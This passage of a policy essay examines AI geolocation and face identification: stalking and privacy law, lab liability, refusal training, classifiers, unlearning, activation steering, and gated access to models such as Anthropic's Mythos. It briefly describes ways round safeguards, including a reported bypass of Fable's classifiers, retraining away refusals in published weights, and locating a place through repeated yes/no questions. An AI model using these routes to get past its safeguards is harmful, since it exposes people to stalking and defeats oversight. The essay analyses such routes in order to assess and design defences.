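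Both laws also exclude publicly available information, which may cover a photo that someone posted for everyone to see. California's attorney general advised in 2022 that an inference can be personal information even if it comes from public sources, as long as the business uses it to build a profile of someone. A chatbot that names one street and doesn't store the answer may not be building a profile.

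### What the user owes

Laws on stalking and doxxing apply to the person who asks. The US federal stalking statute covers someone who uses the internet to harass, intimidate or harm a person, or to watch them with that intent. It requires a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts, that causes fear or serious distress or is reasonably likely to cause such distress. Asking a chatbot for one address is not enough, but the question could be evidence of intent.

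Illinois lets victims of doxxing sue, but only if someone published their details with intent to harm or harass them. The doxxing law doesn't cover a man who finds someone's address and drives there without publishing it. These laws are settled and need no change to cover AI, but they usually apply only after something has gone wrong.

The GDPR is weaker against private users than against labs because it exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption no longer applies if the user posts someone's address publicly, and it is debatable whether it protects a stalker who keeps the address private. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for this processing, so the user's exemption does not cover the lab.

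### What the lab owes, and what it knew

A victim might sue the lab for negligence, which requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and resulting harm. The closest American precedent, *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), involved no AI. Liam Youens paid an online investigation company for information about Amy Boyer, including where she worked. He drove to her workplace and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that stalking was foreseeable enough for an investigator to owe a duty of reasonable care to the person whose details it sells. The court thought this especially true if the investigator knows neither the client nor the client's purpose.

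A chatbot's maker usually knows as little about its users' purposes as Docusearch did. Unlike Docusearch, it does not sell searches for particular people, and most of its users who ask about places mean no harm. The ruling also binds only New Hampshire courts, but it shows that a stalker's crime does not automatically free whoever supplied the information from responsibility.

American judges sometimes express the test for carelessness as

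B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. If B is smaller, leaving out the precaution was careless. For geolocation, B includes the useful answers lost. The lab's own measurements affect P. A lab that has published how often its model finds the right street cannot easily say that it did not foresee someone using it to find a house.

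Plaintiffs already use labs' caution against them in this way. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed in May over Meta's voice models, points out that Meta withheld the weights of one model, Voicebox, because of the risk of misuse, and presents this as proof that Meta could have acted safely elsewhere. No court has accepted these allegations, but they show how a decision to suppress one capability can become evidence about another.

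Ignorance is only a partial defence, because negligence also covers risks that a reasonable company would have discovered. Independent researchers have published geolocation results for years, so a lab could hardly claim now that it had no reason to test for the capability. It may be harder to prove that the model caused the harm. If the stalker could have found the address with an ordinary search, the lab can argue that he would have gone there anyway.

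Product liability claims face a further obstacle because American courts have often declined to treat information as a product. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the design of Character.AI's chatbot to proceed. A victim whose stalker got a correct answer from a chatbot would have to make the unusual argument that the defect was the chatbot's lack of safeguards. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. It covers injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not a loss of privacy alone.

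The FTC could act without waiting for a victim to sue. It can challenge a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency has used this power against companies that sold location data from phones, but so far not against a lab whose model inferred a location. It may be reluctant to do so. In 2024 it charged Rytr, an AI writing service, with giving users the means to produce fake reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025, objecting to condemning a tool merely because people could misuse it.

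### Whether the gap is a fault in the law

The FTC's change of course reflects one view, that the law should punish harmful uses and not restrict the ability itself. On this view, the lack of a statute on inferred location is a sensible choice, because stalking is already a crime whatever tool the stalker uses, and a rule against locating photos would mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong.

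This works well only if victims and the police can detect the use. A woman whose former partner asks a model one question about one photo can't learn of it until he appears at her door, and even then she may not know how he found her.

The other view is that the gap repeats the early history of face search. Illinois passed BIPA in 2008, but *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights* (Ferrero, 2025) recounts that a federal judge in the state was still "unaware of any judicial interpretation of the statute" in 2015. Clearview later built its database largely unnoticed. The delay could be longer for geolocation. Regulators could challenge face search for making templates without consent, which is unlawful whether or not anyone is hurt, but geolocation has no equivalent step.

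The comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, which a lab can still change while a case is pending.

The EU recently adopted a compromise for a different harm. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. According to its preamble, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. The ban applies if a provider intends its system to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the rule only if making the banned material is their purpose. The prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

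A similar rule would suit face naming fairly well, because a lab can test whether its model names private people and train it to stop. A rule for identifying places would be harder to write. A filter can often recognise a forbidden image from the image alone, but a street name does not show why the user wants it. A workable rule would therefore have to depend on signs in the request that the user is trying to find someone, such as asking where a particular person lives. It would miss a stalker who uploads a photo without mentioning the person being stalked.

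## Suppressing a capability

A lab that finds a dangerous ability in its model can suppress it without waiting for a court or regulator, as Google did with face search.

### Google's unreleased face search

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said of face recognition at a technology conference, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it" (Simpson, 2011, *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*). As far as he knew, it was the only technology that Google had built and then decided to stop.

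Later that year Schmidt described the system to an audience at the University of Minnesota. According to the Star Tribune, it took pictures of a room and identified the people in it. If someone faced the camera and had at least 13 photos online, the system had a 50% chance of naming them. He thought almost everyone already had that many, through Facebook or university web pages.

At another event that May, Schmidt said that anyone who built a database of faces would be "crossing the creepy line", according to TIME's *Google*. Computerworld's *Google won't dabble in facial recognition search system* quotes his prediction that "some company" would cross it. PimEyes and Clearview, which both started in 2017, went on to build such databases.

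Google's restraint may therefore have helped delay face search by about six years, but it wasn't the only cause. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview, said in a talk at UVA Law that face recognition worked well only after computers got faster, machine learning advanced and online photos became plentiful. Clearview's main founder, who had previously made iPhone quizzes and an app called Trump Hair, could build a face search engine because the main components had become open source. In 2011 few small companies could have matched Google, and Facebook, which had developed similar technology, also held it back. Hill calls Clearview's advantage "ethical arbitrage", because the company was willing to release what larger companies would not.

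If Google had launched face search, a huge number of people would have had access to it at once, and rivals would have had a reason to copy it. The delay was probably worthwhile, though nobody can measure how many people it protected. But face search eventually came from companies that are harder to hold to account. PimEyes had a staff of about 12 in 2023 (Allyn, 2023, *'Too dangerous'*). According to Hill, its headquarters are in the United Arab Emirates, its legal services are in the Caribbean, and the person who heads it is in Georgia.

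Google also kept the technology. Within two months of Schmidt's remarks, it bought Pittsburgh Pattern Recognition, a face recognition company. Simpson, a consumer campaigner, concluded that nobody should place much trust in what Schmidt said. This seems too harsh, because Google still had not released a search engine for strangers' faces in 2023. But it later used face grouping in its photo app, which led to its settlement in Illinois.

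Google's decision not to offer face search was easier than a lab's decision about photo geolocation, for two reasons. Face search was a separate product, so Google could leave it out without making anything else worse. Hardly anyone else could offer it either, whereas anyone can already download a model that locates photos well, such as Kimi K3.

### How OpenAI treated faces and places in GPT-4V

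OpenAI could not simply leave face recognition out of GPT-4V, because the ability came with the model. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, said in July 2023 that the model could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not his employees, according to the Deccan Herald. One of Agarwal's concerns was that it might mistake one well-known technology executive for another. Releasing the face recognition ability could also have caused legal trouble in Illinois and Europe.

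OpenAI tested the model on public collections of photos of celebrities and members of Congress, and used photos of its own employees to represent private and semi-private people. After the refusal training, the model declined more than 98% of requests to identify the people in these photos, and its accuracy at naming them fell to 0%.

GPT-4V's accuracy was 0% because it almost always declined to choose an answer. The score does not mean that the model had forgotten the faces. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as multiple choice with five options, so a model that had forgotten the faces and guessed would have scored about 20%.

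OpenAI also trained GPT-4V not to say whether two photos showed the same person, to refuse most questions about age or race, and not to guess at things a photo cannot show, such as someone's personality.

For private people, the 98% figure overstates what the training achieved, since the model could barely name them before. The people it stopped naming were mostly politicians and film stars, whom other software could already identify. The training was useful mainly because OpenAI then had a rule and a test in place before later models learned more faces. The figure also comes from OpenAI's own test requests, and real users may phrase theirs differently. Even at exactly 98%, a million requests could produce up to 20,000 answers.

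OpenAI left geolocation open in GPT-4V because it could help people searching for an item or a place, and because the model rarely located a photo more precisely than the city. That was reasonable in 2023, but by 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was placing many photos within 1 km. The GPT-4V system card gave no level of accuracy at which OpenAI would restrict geolocation. A lab that leaves an ability open because it is weak should set such a threshold in advance.

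The law was much stricter about faces than about places, and the two decisions match the law better than they match the danger. OpenAI almost completely suppressed GPT-4V's ability to identify people from their faces, even though the model could name few people whom a stalker would need help to identify. Legal risk may have been one reason for this caution.

### What blind users lost

Suppressing face recognition first hurt the blind people testing GPT-4V through the Be My Eyes app. Jonathan Mosen, who runs an employment agency in New Zealand, had used it in a hotel bathroom to tell the shampoo from the conditioner. Then the app stopped describing people's faces to him, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy reasons. Mosen felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

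Mike Buckley, the head of Be My Eyes, raised the problem in a speech (published as Buckley (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind*) at the National Federation of the Blind's convention in July 2023. He said the system had blurred the face of the federation's president in a photo he had just taken on stage. He asked how blind people were supposed to use it for social media, or for holiday cards with pictures of their grandchildren.

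Most of these complaints were about the lack of basic descriptions of faces. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) stressed that users were asking for these, not identification. Without such descriptions, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. Be My Eyes warned that the app might refuse to process some pictures of people at all while the company looked for a solution.

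Blurring faces removed too much information. It hid the face before the model processed the image, so the model could not identify a woman or detect that she was smiling. Refusal training preserves more of the model's usefulness because the model still processes the whole image and withholds only certain answers.

OpenAI's plan to let the app describe faces without naming anyone would leave blind users at a disadvantage, since a sighted person can recognise a friend across a room. OpenAI wrote that it hoped to let blind people identify others someday, once it had dealt with concerns about privacy and bias. But naming a user's friends doesn't require a model that can name strangers. Facebook's old tagging feature named friends for blind users, and a similar tool could store face templates only for friends who had agreed to it.

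### Company policies on naming people

In 2023 the large companies all restricted face naming in their chatbots, but not consistently. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reports that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, deleted any photo of a person that a user uploaded, while Google Lens, its image search tool, correctly named Sam Altman from his picture. Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces, but then recommended other services where the user could look for the person.

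The policies have since diverged, and Anthropic's is the strictest. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers, covers current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and says that Claude refuses to name people in images, even celebrities. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits using its products to build face recognition databases without consent. In mid-2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model declined by default to name even a former US president, while Google's Gemini readily named politicians and film actors.

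Letting a model name public figures helps with captioning news photos or searching an archive, and it adds little danger for people whose faces are already famous. But it is hard to decide who counts as public. If a lab lets its model name anyone it recognises, who gets named depends on how many captioned photos of each person were in the training data. If models come to need fewer photos to learn a face, as OpenAI predicted, they will gradually start naming local councillors, teachers and people who were once in the news. A lab could set a firmer limit with a list of public figures. Google let well-known people opt out of its celebrity recognition software, and Agarwal said in 2023 that OpenAI was considering the same approach.

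Anthropic's guide has no equivalent rule about places. It says that Claude receives no metadata from uploaded images, so the model can't read any coordinates a phone stored in the file. The model can still work out the location from what the image shows.

### Filtering and unlearning

The earliest way a lab can suppress an ability is to filter the training data. A classifier scores each item, and the lab deletes those that score above a threshold and trains the model on the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes this for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images. OpenAI filtered out abusive material and dangerous information about weapons, and reduced the amount of personal information. When people opted their images out of training, OpenAI used a digital fingerprint of each image to remove every copy.

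Filtering training data is a fairly good way to keep a model from identifying faces. A lab could delete the names from captions of private people's photos and leave the rest of the text, and the model would still learn what a beard or a smile looks like. To keep a model from identifying places, the lab would have to remove much of what it wants the model to know, including maps, travel guides and photos of shop signs. OpenAI found that most of its effective safety measures came after the first stage of training, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. A street name, for example, is harmless in most conversations.

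Another problem is that the lab has to know what to filter before it starts training, but it often discovers an untargeted capability only in the finished model. Retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive.

Unlearning avoids this by changing a model after training. The lab collects a "forget set" of examples of the unwanted ability, such as photos paired with exact locations, and a "retain set" of ordinary tasks. A simple version then adjusts the model's parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

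L = L_retain − λ · L_forget

L_retain and L_forget are the model's average prediction errors on the two sets, and λ sets the weight on forgetting. Because of the minus sign, the adjustments push errors up on the forget set while keeping them low on the retain set. A larger λ removes more of the ability but is more likely to damage other abilities.

Unlearning results are hard to trust. A model can score badly on the forget set because it has learned to give wrong answers, while most of the knowledge remains in its parameters. Researchers have often restored "unlearned" knowledge with a little further training. The retain set also protects only the skills the lab thought to include.

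### Refusals and classifiers

In refusal training, the lab collects requests that the model should refuse and similar ones that it should answer. It writes or reviews a good reply to each and trains the model to produce such replies. It then tests the model on new requests of both kinds, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the requests it should refuse.

OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, but still to recognise famous quotations. The model should name Abraham Lincoln as the author if an unknown person reads out the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but it should not name a celebrity who says something ordinary.

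| | Early model | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly refused | 83% | 98% |
| Correctly answered | 70% | 83% |

Both scores rose, so the model had learned to tell the two kinds of request apart, not just to refuse more often. It still got about one in six legitimate requests wrong. Telling them apart was also easier than judging why somebody wants a location, because the recording itself shows whether the words are a famous quotation.

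Users can circumvent refusals, because the training changes when a model answers and leaves most of its knowledge in place.

Labs therefore also add classifiers. An input classifier checks the request before the model processes it. For GPT-4V, OpenAI extracted any text in an uploaded image and checked it for forbidden requests. An output classifier checks the answer before or while the user receives it.

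OpenAI used an output classifier to suppress another unwanted ability. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice in its replies, an ability that could be used for fraud by impersonation. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices made with actors. It also added a classifier that compares the model's speech with the chosen voice during generation and ends the conversation if they differ. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false.

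This success is unlikely to carry over to geolocation. The voice classifier has a short list of permitted outputs and can block everything else. No such list exists for places, because the same address can be appropriate to give one user but dangerous to give another.

### Limiting how precise an answer is

A lab can also let the model answer but limit the detail. The name of the country is enough for most people curious about a holiday photo, but of little use to someone trying to find a particular house. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024), by Ethan Mendes and colleagues, was an early study of this approach. They tried instructing models to monitor their own answers, and also trained separate moderation models. The second method is expensive to adapt, because a lab may need to train a new model for each policy on how much detail to allow.

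Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, looked for a method that needs no retraining. They used 1,198 photos from the benchmark built by Yang and colleagues, in which human annotators had chosen the right amount of detail for each photo:

- **Level A:** no location, or nothing more specific than a continent or similar region
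- **Level B:** the country or city
- **Level C:** a precise location, such as a named site or an address

A photo of a private living room might call for level A, and one of a famous monument for level C. The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 11 billion parameters. By default, the models often chose the wrong level. Llama 3.2, for example, gave too much detail for 41% of the photos and too little for 21%.

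The researchers then fitted a simple linear formula to predict the right level from a model's hidden state just before the first word of each reply. A hidden state is the model's internal features at one step of processing. The formula was right for 54% to 59% of photos, while the models' replies were right for 28% to 47%. The models had therefore computed information about how sensitive a photo was that they did not reliably use in their replies.

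The levels also lay roughly in order along one direction. The shift in the average hidden state from A to B was similar in direction to the shift from B to C, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.93 at each model's best layer. The method uses this direction in two steps.

1. **Choose a level.** The system computes a score, u = (h − h̄) · a, where h is the hidden state for the new request, h̄ is the average hidden state and a is the direction that runs from permissive to restrictive. A high score means level A, a middling one level B and a low one level C.
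2. **Steer the answer.** As the model writes, the system adds αv to its hidden state at each word. The list v is the average difference between the model's states when it gives answers at the chosen level and when it gives level B answers, and α sets the strength. For level B the system changes nothing.

| Model | Right level | Too much detail | Too little detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40% → 54% | 23% → 17% | 37% → 29% |
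| Qwen3.5-4B | 47% → 59% | 44% → 31% | 9% → 11% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 39% → 54% | 41% → 28% | 21% → 18% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33% → 54% | 26% → 19% | 41% → 27% |

Steering improved every model, and in three of the four it reduced both excessive detail and excessive vagueness. A written privacy policy in the instructions mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. With Llama, the policy cut excessive detail to 24% of photos but left 41% of answers too vague.

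The method is too unreliable to protect anyone on its own. On the level A photos, where the model should have revealed almost nothing, two of the steered models gave too much detail about a third of the time, and the other two did so more than half the time. The larger problem was the first step, which chose the correct level for only 56% to 65% of photos. But even when the researchers supplied the correct level, the steered answers matched it only 65% to 74% of the time.

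The results were even weaker on DoxBench, a second set of photos sorted by privacy risk. Steering raised all four models' accuracy to between 30% and 44%. But 65 of the 101 test photos belonged in level A, so a system that always withheld the location would have been right 64% of the time.

Simpler methods sometimes worked better than steering. Ordinary further training worked better on Qwen3.5 and Llama but worse on the other two models. Telling Qwen3.5 in words which level to use gave the right detail for 65% of photos, compared with 59% for steering. Qwen3.5 was also the best of the four models before any intervention. This suggests that a leading model, which follows instructions far better, may not need steering once the system has chosen a level.

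A deeper limitation is that the photo alone determines how precise the answer is. A woman who asks where her old living room was gets a vague answer, while a stalker with a picture of her outside a well-known café may get a precise one. The approach does handle the common case of someone who uploads a photo of a private scene and gives no reason. A refusal rule based on the user's words would miss that case, as would a list of forbidden places.

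### Whether suppression damages other skills

The main argument against removing geolocation from a model is that doing so would damage the model's reading, vision and world knowledge, which geolocation draws on.

Geolocation draws on these skills, but abilities that share skills need not improve or decline together. GPT-5's poor performance in Bellingcat's small 2025 test is weak evidence of this.

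Chen and colleagues tested more directly how much steering harms a model's general abilities. They gave the steered models about 200 questions from each of three general benchmarks, which cover everyday questions about images, reading text in images, and university-level problems. Steering lowered the score by less than 3 percentage points in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 4.3 points in the other.

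Cruder methods than steering did more damage to InstructBLIP's other skills. After further training on location answers, the model scored 44% on the everyday image questions, compared with 75% when steered. With a privacy policy in its instructions, it scored 11% on reading text in images, compared with 29% when steered. This damage need not come from entanglement, because a small, older model can lose unrelated skills whenever a developer trains it on a narrow task, or can follow a long instruction so badly that it stops answering properly.

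These results count against the claim that any suppression must make a model less useful. They don't test the stronger claim about removal, because steering changes only the model's output and leaves its knowledge intact. GPT-4V's refusals and every classifier also leave that knowledge intact. A lab that hosts its model can therefore withhold precise locations without much harm to other skills, although it can't yet do so reliably. A lab that plans to publish the weights has a harder problem, since anyone who downloads them can switch off the steering or train the refusals away.

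Knowledge of faces is probably much less entangled with a model's other knowledge than knowledge of places is. Describing a face requires no names, and most users would lose nothing if a model forgot which name goes with which private person. Knowledge of places is harder to divide, but the most dangerous part may be separable too. Recognising Portugal by its trees and road signs takes general knowledge, while recognising a particular street may depend more on learned details of that street. If so, a lab could remove some street-level knowledge and keep the rest. Researchers could test this by unlearning precise locations in a strong model, checking whether that knowledge returns after a little further training, and measuring the model's reading and general knowledge before and after. Apparently nobody has published such a test.

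## Gating a capability

A lab that cannot remove a dangerous ability, or wants to keep its benefits, can limit who uses it. Such a gate has five parts:

1. Eligibility: which people or organisations may apply.
2. Checks: how the provider confirms who they are and what they want the capability for.
3. Logging: what the provider or the customer records about each use.
4. Audit: who reads those records.
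5. Withdrawal: how a user loses access, and how quickly.

A gate can be strict on one of these and almost absent on another.

### Three gates around faces and places

Until June 2022, anyone with a Microsoft cloud account could use the company's face-matching service. Microsoft then required new customers to apply and choose an approved purpose, such as checking that a driver is the registered account holder. Existing customers had until June 2023 to get approval. Face detection, which finds a face in a picture without identifying the person, stayed open to everyone. Microsoft also withdrew tools that guessed people's emotions, age or gender, though it kept some of them for its app for blind users. It barred US police departments, which it had refused to supply since 2020 without a national law.

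Clearview made almost the opposite choice, selling mainly to police and other government agencies after its settlement with the ACLU closed off most private sales. Each agency decides which of its staff get accounts. Officers enter a case number and a type of crime before they search, and an administrator at the agency can review their searches.

GeoSpy, the geolocation tool later renamed Raven, was at first open to the public. In January 2025 Joseph Cox reported for 404 Media that members of its public chat group had asked for help finding particular women. The founder had pushed back against some of these requests, but the company closed the tool to the public only after Cox asked for comment, and it continued to sell to police.

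| | Microsoft's face service | Clearview | GeoSpy | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Customers with an approved use, but no US police | Mainly government agencies | Mainly police and other professional customers | About 50 organisations, mostly maintainers of important software |
| Checks | Microsoft reviews the stated use | The agency picks users, who enter a case number | Little public detail | Anthropic vets each organisation |
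| Logging | Templates the customer stores, but no photos | Each user's searches | Little public detail | Classifiers flag suspicious requests |
| Audit | Microsoft | The agency itself | Little public detail | Anthropic |
| Withdrawal | Microsoft can suspend a customer | The agency or Clearview closes an account | The company ended public access | Anthropic can end access |

Microsoft approves a use, while Clearview and GeoSpy approve a kind of customer. Confirming that a searcher is a police officer doesn't show why he is looking for a particular woman. Microsoft checks the purpose at the start but has little way of seeing whether the customer keeps to it. A better gate would check both the customer and each search, without leaving the search checks to the customer.

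### Claude Mythos Preview

The fourth gate in the table is the best documented, and the only one around a general-purpose model. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their developers did not know about. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine.

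Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test of whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, cite this skill as one of Anthropic's main reasons for gating the model. They worried most that it could combine several small weaknesses into a complete attack. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, agreed that the model was a major advance in building attacks.

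Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the model's hacking ability to "its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have this ability, and that it followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. Digital Watch's account leaves open the possibility that training included a few security exercises among many programming tasks, but on either account Anthropic was not aiming for the hacking ability.

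Anthropic announced the gate on 7 April under the name Project Glasswing. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and allowed only cybersecurity work. According to the system card, the company's safety policy did not require any of this, so Anthropic's managers used their own judgement to impose the gate rather than applying a threshold set in advance.

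Anthropic placed very few restrictions on the organisations it gave access to. Classifiers monitored the model's internal features for three kinds of request: those with almost no innocent use, such as writing a computer worm; those with some innocent uses but serious potential for harm, such as building an attack; and usually innocent ones, such as looking for flaws. The classifiers alerted Anthropic but blocked nothing, because blocking would have interrupted the defenders' work. Protection therefore depended mainly on choosing the right organisations.

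By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking or certain kinds of biology, the app passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. If the request comes through a developer's own software, the system blocks it by default. Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks and about as well as Mythos 5 on almost everything else.

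The split let millions of people use the model's harmless abilities without waiting for the dangerous ones to become safe. But to launch sooner, Anthropic built classifiers that put catching as much as possible ahead of precision, and many users complained that they blocked too much.

The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Outside testers had spent weeks on the safeguards without finding a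 way to unlock Fable's hacking skills broadly.

In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American users, after the two sides worked on the risks (department letter, quoted in Fortune, 2026). About 100 organisations got it back first, according to *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (Engadget, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

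The episode is evidence both for and against gating hosted models. Anthropic could withdraw a model from all its users within hours, which nobody can do with published weights. But defenders lost access along with everyone else, for reasons the government did not fully explain even to Anthropic. A gate also needs a rule for who may close it and on what evidence.

### From selected partners to published tiers

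Anthropic has since made two changes to the gate. The first, in August, let more people benefit from Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a user can steer the model towards an attack. A company can instead submit its own code to a scanning product and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, without writing instructions for Mythos itself.

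In October Anthropic replaced private selection with published rules. Applicants now choose among three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
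| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their work. An in-house team applying for the second tier must also show evidence of its skills and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the third tier together with the US government.

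Most users must let Anthropic keep records of their requests so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period is 30 days, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current model. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time and at its sole discretion. Its guide to the programme mentions no outside auditor, which leaves Anthropic to write the rules, admit the users and judge their conduct. Digital Watch criticised the original Glasswing for concentrating these roles, and Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

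A gate for locating people could borrow the authorisation rule from security testing, where a tester has to show that the system's owner agrees to the attack. Someone searching with a photo would similarly have to show that the person in it agrees. This would allow them to sort their own holiday albums but not to trace a former partner. Searches for missing people and criminal suspects would need a different justification, since the person cannot or will not agree.

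Falling back to a weaker model would work much less well for photo geolocation than for hacking. It protects against hacking because Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at building attacks. But in Anthropic's photo test, the weaker Opus 5 came within 1 km of the right location more than three-quarters as often as Mythos 5, so passing a stalker's question to a weaker model would do little to stop him. The system would have to limit the precision of the answer instead.

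A tool that locates photos could be limited to yes-or-no answers and still help people who check whether pictures are genuine. A journalist, for example, often needs to know only whether a photo comes from the city its caption names. But a user who could ask about any area could find the location by repeatedly halving the map, and 20 answers are enough to pick one place out of about a million, so the tool would also need a cap on questions per photo.

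### What a head start can fix

Anthropic's case for giving defenders access first depends on the fact that repairing a software flaw protects everyone who installs the update from attackers who later find the same flaw. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so gating the model was a way to use that time for repairs.

How much a head start achieves depends on the speed of repairs. If defenders know of F flaws and repair r of them a month, the number left after T months is

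F − rT

If there are 10,000 flaws and developers repair 1,000 a month, a six-month lead leaves 4,000 unrepaired when attackers catch up. At 200 repairs a month, 8,800 remain. In practice, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, according to Digital Watch, and in June Anthropic named checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the bottleneck. The partners' 10,000 discoveries therefore show that gated access helped defenders find many flaws, but they don't show how much safer the defenders became.

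No similar repair exists for faces, and even if one website deletes a woman's photos, other sites may hold copies. She would be as easy to identify after a period of restricted access as before it.

Defenders can do a little more to protect places. A social network with early access could run the model on each photo before posting it and warn the user if the view from a window gives away the street. A women's refuge could check its own website for pictures that reveal where it is. Google already lets residents ask it to blur their homes on Street View, which removes one source of comparison images. But each of these steps protects one photo or one house, whereas a software update can protect millions of computers. They also don't help with pictures that people have already copied, and the person at risk often doesn't control the account that posted the picture.

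So a gate on hacking skills can be temporary, because the danger from known flaws falls as developers fix them. A gate on face search or precise geolocation would have to stay in place indefinitely, and its value would depend almost entirely on who was given access.

### Whom the gate lets in

The main objection to gating is that restricting a tool like face search to governments keeps out nosy neighbours but equips organisations that can arrest, deport or blackmail the people they find. A bank with early access to Mythos mostly examines its own software, whereas a police force with face search examines other people. Anthropic has caught state operators using Claude for surveillance, and a rule that favoured government customers might have admitted some of them.

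Police can also do serious harm without meaning to. In January 2020, Detroit officers wrongly arrested Robert Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a blurry image from the shop's security video to his driving licence photo. A security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, then picked Williams from a set of photos. Police held him for about 30 hours.

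In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking and held her for about 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, but the woman police were looking for did not appear pregnant in the video. Since 2019, Detroit's policy had been to treat a face search match as a lead, not as proof.

Clearview restricts who can use its tool, but its customers have made the same mistake. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. A Louisiana sheriff's office had used Clearview to identify him. He spent nearly a week in jail.

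All three are Black. In each case the officers had lawful access to the tool and were investigating a real crime, so a check on their identity or general purpose would not have stopped them. They went wrong after the search, when they treated a resemblance as evidence.

Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years:

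- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because a witness picks that person from a photo line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence.
- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
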